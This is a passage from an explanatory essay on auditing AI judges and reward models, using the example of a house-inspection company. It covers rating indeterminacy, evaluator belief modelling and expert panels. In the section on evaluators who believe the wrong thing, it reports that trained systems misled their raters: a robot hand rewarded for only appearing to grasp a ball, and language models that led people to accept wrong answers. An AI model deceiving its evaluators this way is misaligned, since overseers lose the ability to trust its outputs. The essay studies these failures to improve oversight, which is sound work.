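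This suggests that the company's surveyors could study each building once and list its defects instead of comparing reports. An AI judge could then check every report on that building against the list. The company could reuse the list in later audits because it stays valid when the policy changes, whereas a verdict on two reports covers only those two. It would still need some direct verdicts from surveyors to correct the judge's remaining errors, especially on matters of professional judgement that a list doesn't settle. Such matters also arise in legal writing, where *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that an AI grader's marks on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from those of the examining committee.

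### Pairs with more than one reasonable verdict

Human verdicts also have problems, even when nobody has made a mistake. A surveyor comparing two reports on a crack might prefer the cautious one if the client is buying the house and the shorter one if the client already lives there. If the instructions don't mention the client, either choice is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may consider several answers correct.

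Most audits force the rater to choose one answer, which hides whether the rater would also have accepted the other. Suppose 100 surveyors judge a pair of reports, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. In one case, 60 accept only A and 40 accept only B. In another, 30 accept only A, 10 accept only B, and the other 60 would accept either and split evenly when forced to choose. If the reward model picks B, 60 surveyors would object in the first case but only 30 in the second. Guerdan and colleagues proved that ratings can't distinguish such cases unless the scale has an option for every combination of acceptable answers, such as "either is acceptable".

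They tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with nine commercial models as candidate judges. Each judge answered once by choosing a single rating (a forced choice) and once by listing every rating it considered reasonable. The human data contained only forced choices, so they varied the assumed rate at which people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They selected a judge in two ways, by its agreement with people's forced choices and by how closely its lists matched the modelled human lists. Finally, they compared the selected judges on practical jobs such as deciding which outputs to filter out.

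Judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31 per cent worse than those chosen by the new method. In the toxicity example from an earlier version of the paper, the best of eight judges came seventh when the team ranked them by forced choices.

The 31 per cent is a worst case, and it depends on human opinions that were modelled rather than collected. When few people would have accepted a second answer, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as the new method. Having people rate about 100 items in both formats was enough to recover most of the benefit.

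Indeterminate pairs can make even a perfect reward model fail the company's bar. Suppose surveyors would accept either report in 40 of the 200 audited pairs, but the form makes them choose. Their choices in those pairs would be close to random, so a perfect reward model would disagree with about 20 of them and fail with an apparent error rate of about 10 per cent. If the form had an "either" option and the company applied its bar only to the 160 clear pairs, the reward model could make up to 9 errors and still pass. The company has to set that rule before the audit, and the rule has to appear in the certificate.

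### Evaluators who believe the wrong thing

A policy trained on human approval can also make its evaluators less accurate. In 2017, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that after training on human feedback, language models misled people with limited time or expertise into accepting more wrong answers to questions and more faulty programs. Those models are now old, but Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided with its grader more as training went on, which gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

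The inspection company's surveyors can therefore become less accurate during training, along with the reward model. The company can check for this by planting defects in the notes that accompany the photographs, or by deleting known defects from the current policy's reports, and counting how many omissions the surveyors catch. If they caught 95 of 100 before training and catch 80 afterwards, their verdicts on the new reports deserve less trust.

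*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback based on what the evaluator believed. If someone praises the robot hand because she thinks it is holding the ball, her praise is evidence that she values grasping, so the developer should reward grasping.

In their theory, the quality of a piece of behaviour is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights express what the evaluator values. Her feedback applies the same weights to the features she believes are present:

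- true quality = Σ (weight × actual strength of the feature)
- feedback = Σ (weight × believed strength of the feature)

A developer who knows the beliefs can solve for the weights, then apply them to the facts. Suppose a reader scores two reports on how many defects they identify and how clear they are.

| | Defects identified | Defects the reader thinks it identifies | Clarity | Reader's score |
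|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Report B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If d is the weight on a defect and c the weight on clarity, her scores give 3d + c = 7 and 2d = 4, so d = 2 and c = 1. By her own values, report A is really worth 1 × 2 + 1 = 3 and report B is worth 4. She would have preferred B if she had known what A left out.

The calculation works because the two reports gave her different combinations of beliefs. If she had scored only report A, the developer would know that 3d + c is 7 but couldn't determine each weight. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs, across everything she sees, span all the combinations of features that can occur.

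Nobody can list all of a real person's beliefs and concepts, but the paper shows that a looser model of the person is enough, provided the model's features translate linearly into the person's own in a way that fits their beliefs. It suggests building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments with human evaluators.

Even a perfect model of the reader's beliefs would only reveal what she values. To score report A correctly, the company still has to know that the report identifies one defect, which it can't learn from an opinion survey. Surveyors could put a modest version of the idea into practice now by writing down which defects they think each report covers and having a colleague check those lists against the photographs.

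### Which audits can be repaired

Panels of experts greatly reduce random errors. If each surveyor is independently wrong on 5 per cent of pairs, a majority vote of three is wrong on about 0.7 per cent. With three surveyors judging each pair, the 200-pair audit would take 300 hours instead of 100.

A panel doesn't remove mistakes that all its members make, and its members disagree on some items. Krumdick and colleagues' annotators had reference answers and could look things up, but all three gave the same definite verdict on only 54 per cent of the answers. The team dropped 14 per cent as ambiguous. That is reasonable when comparing judges, but a company that dropped 14 per cent of its pairs could no longer apply a 10 per cent bar to the whole batch.

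AI can help surveyors find defects that they all tend to miss, because a model can go through every photograph and point out the ones that contradict the report. Surveyors should record their own verdict before they see the AI's evidence, and change it only if that evidence convinces them. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Testing surveyors on reports with planted omissions can show whether they catch more with the AI's help.

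These remedies suit tasks where someone can find the truth by looking hard enough. A surveyor can spot a missed crack in the photographs, or lift a floorboard if the photographs are unclear. When a later outcome reveals the right answer, the company can check the surveyors' judgments against it.

Other tasks are beyond any available expert. Suppose the reports recommend repairs for a new cladding material that may take 30 years to fail. Surveyors might agree about which recommendation is better, but nobody could yet tell whether they were right.

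When no human has judged outputs on a task, researchers can test the judging method on easier tasks where experts know the answers. In this design, called sandwiching, non-experts judge outputs with AI assistance but without seeing the experts' answers, and the researchers count how often the two groups agree. For example, homeowners with an AI assistant could compare reports that surveyors have already judged. If the homeowners judge nearly as well as the surveyors, the same kind of assistance might help surveyors judge work beyond their own expertise.

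That last step is again a transfer between tasks, and the tasks with known answers are probably easier. Until the cladding has had time to fail, an audit can certify only how often the reward model agrees with surveyors, so the certificate should describe the model's error rate as its rate of disagreement with surveyors.
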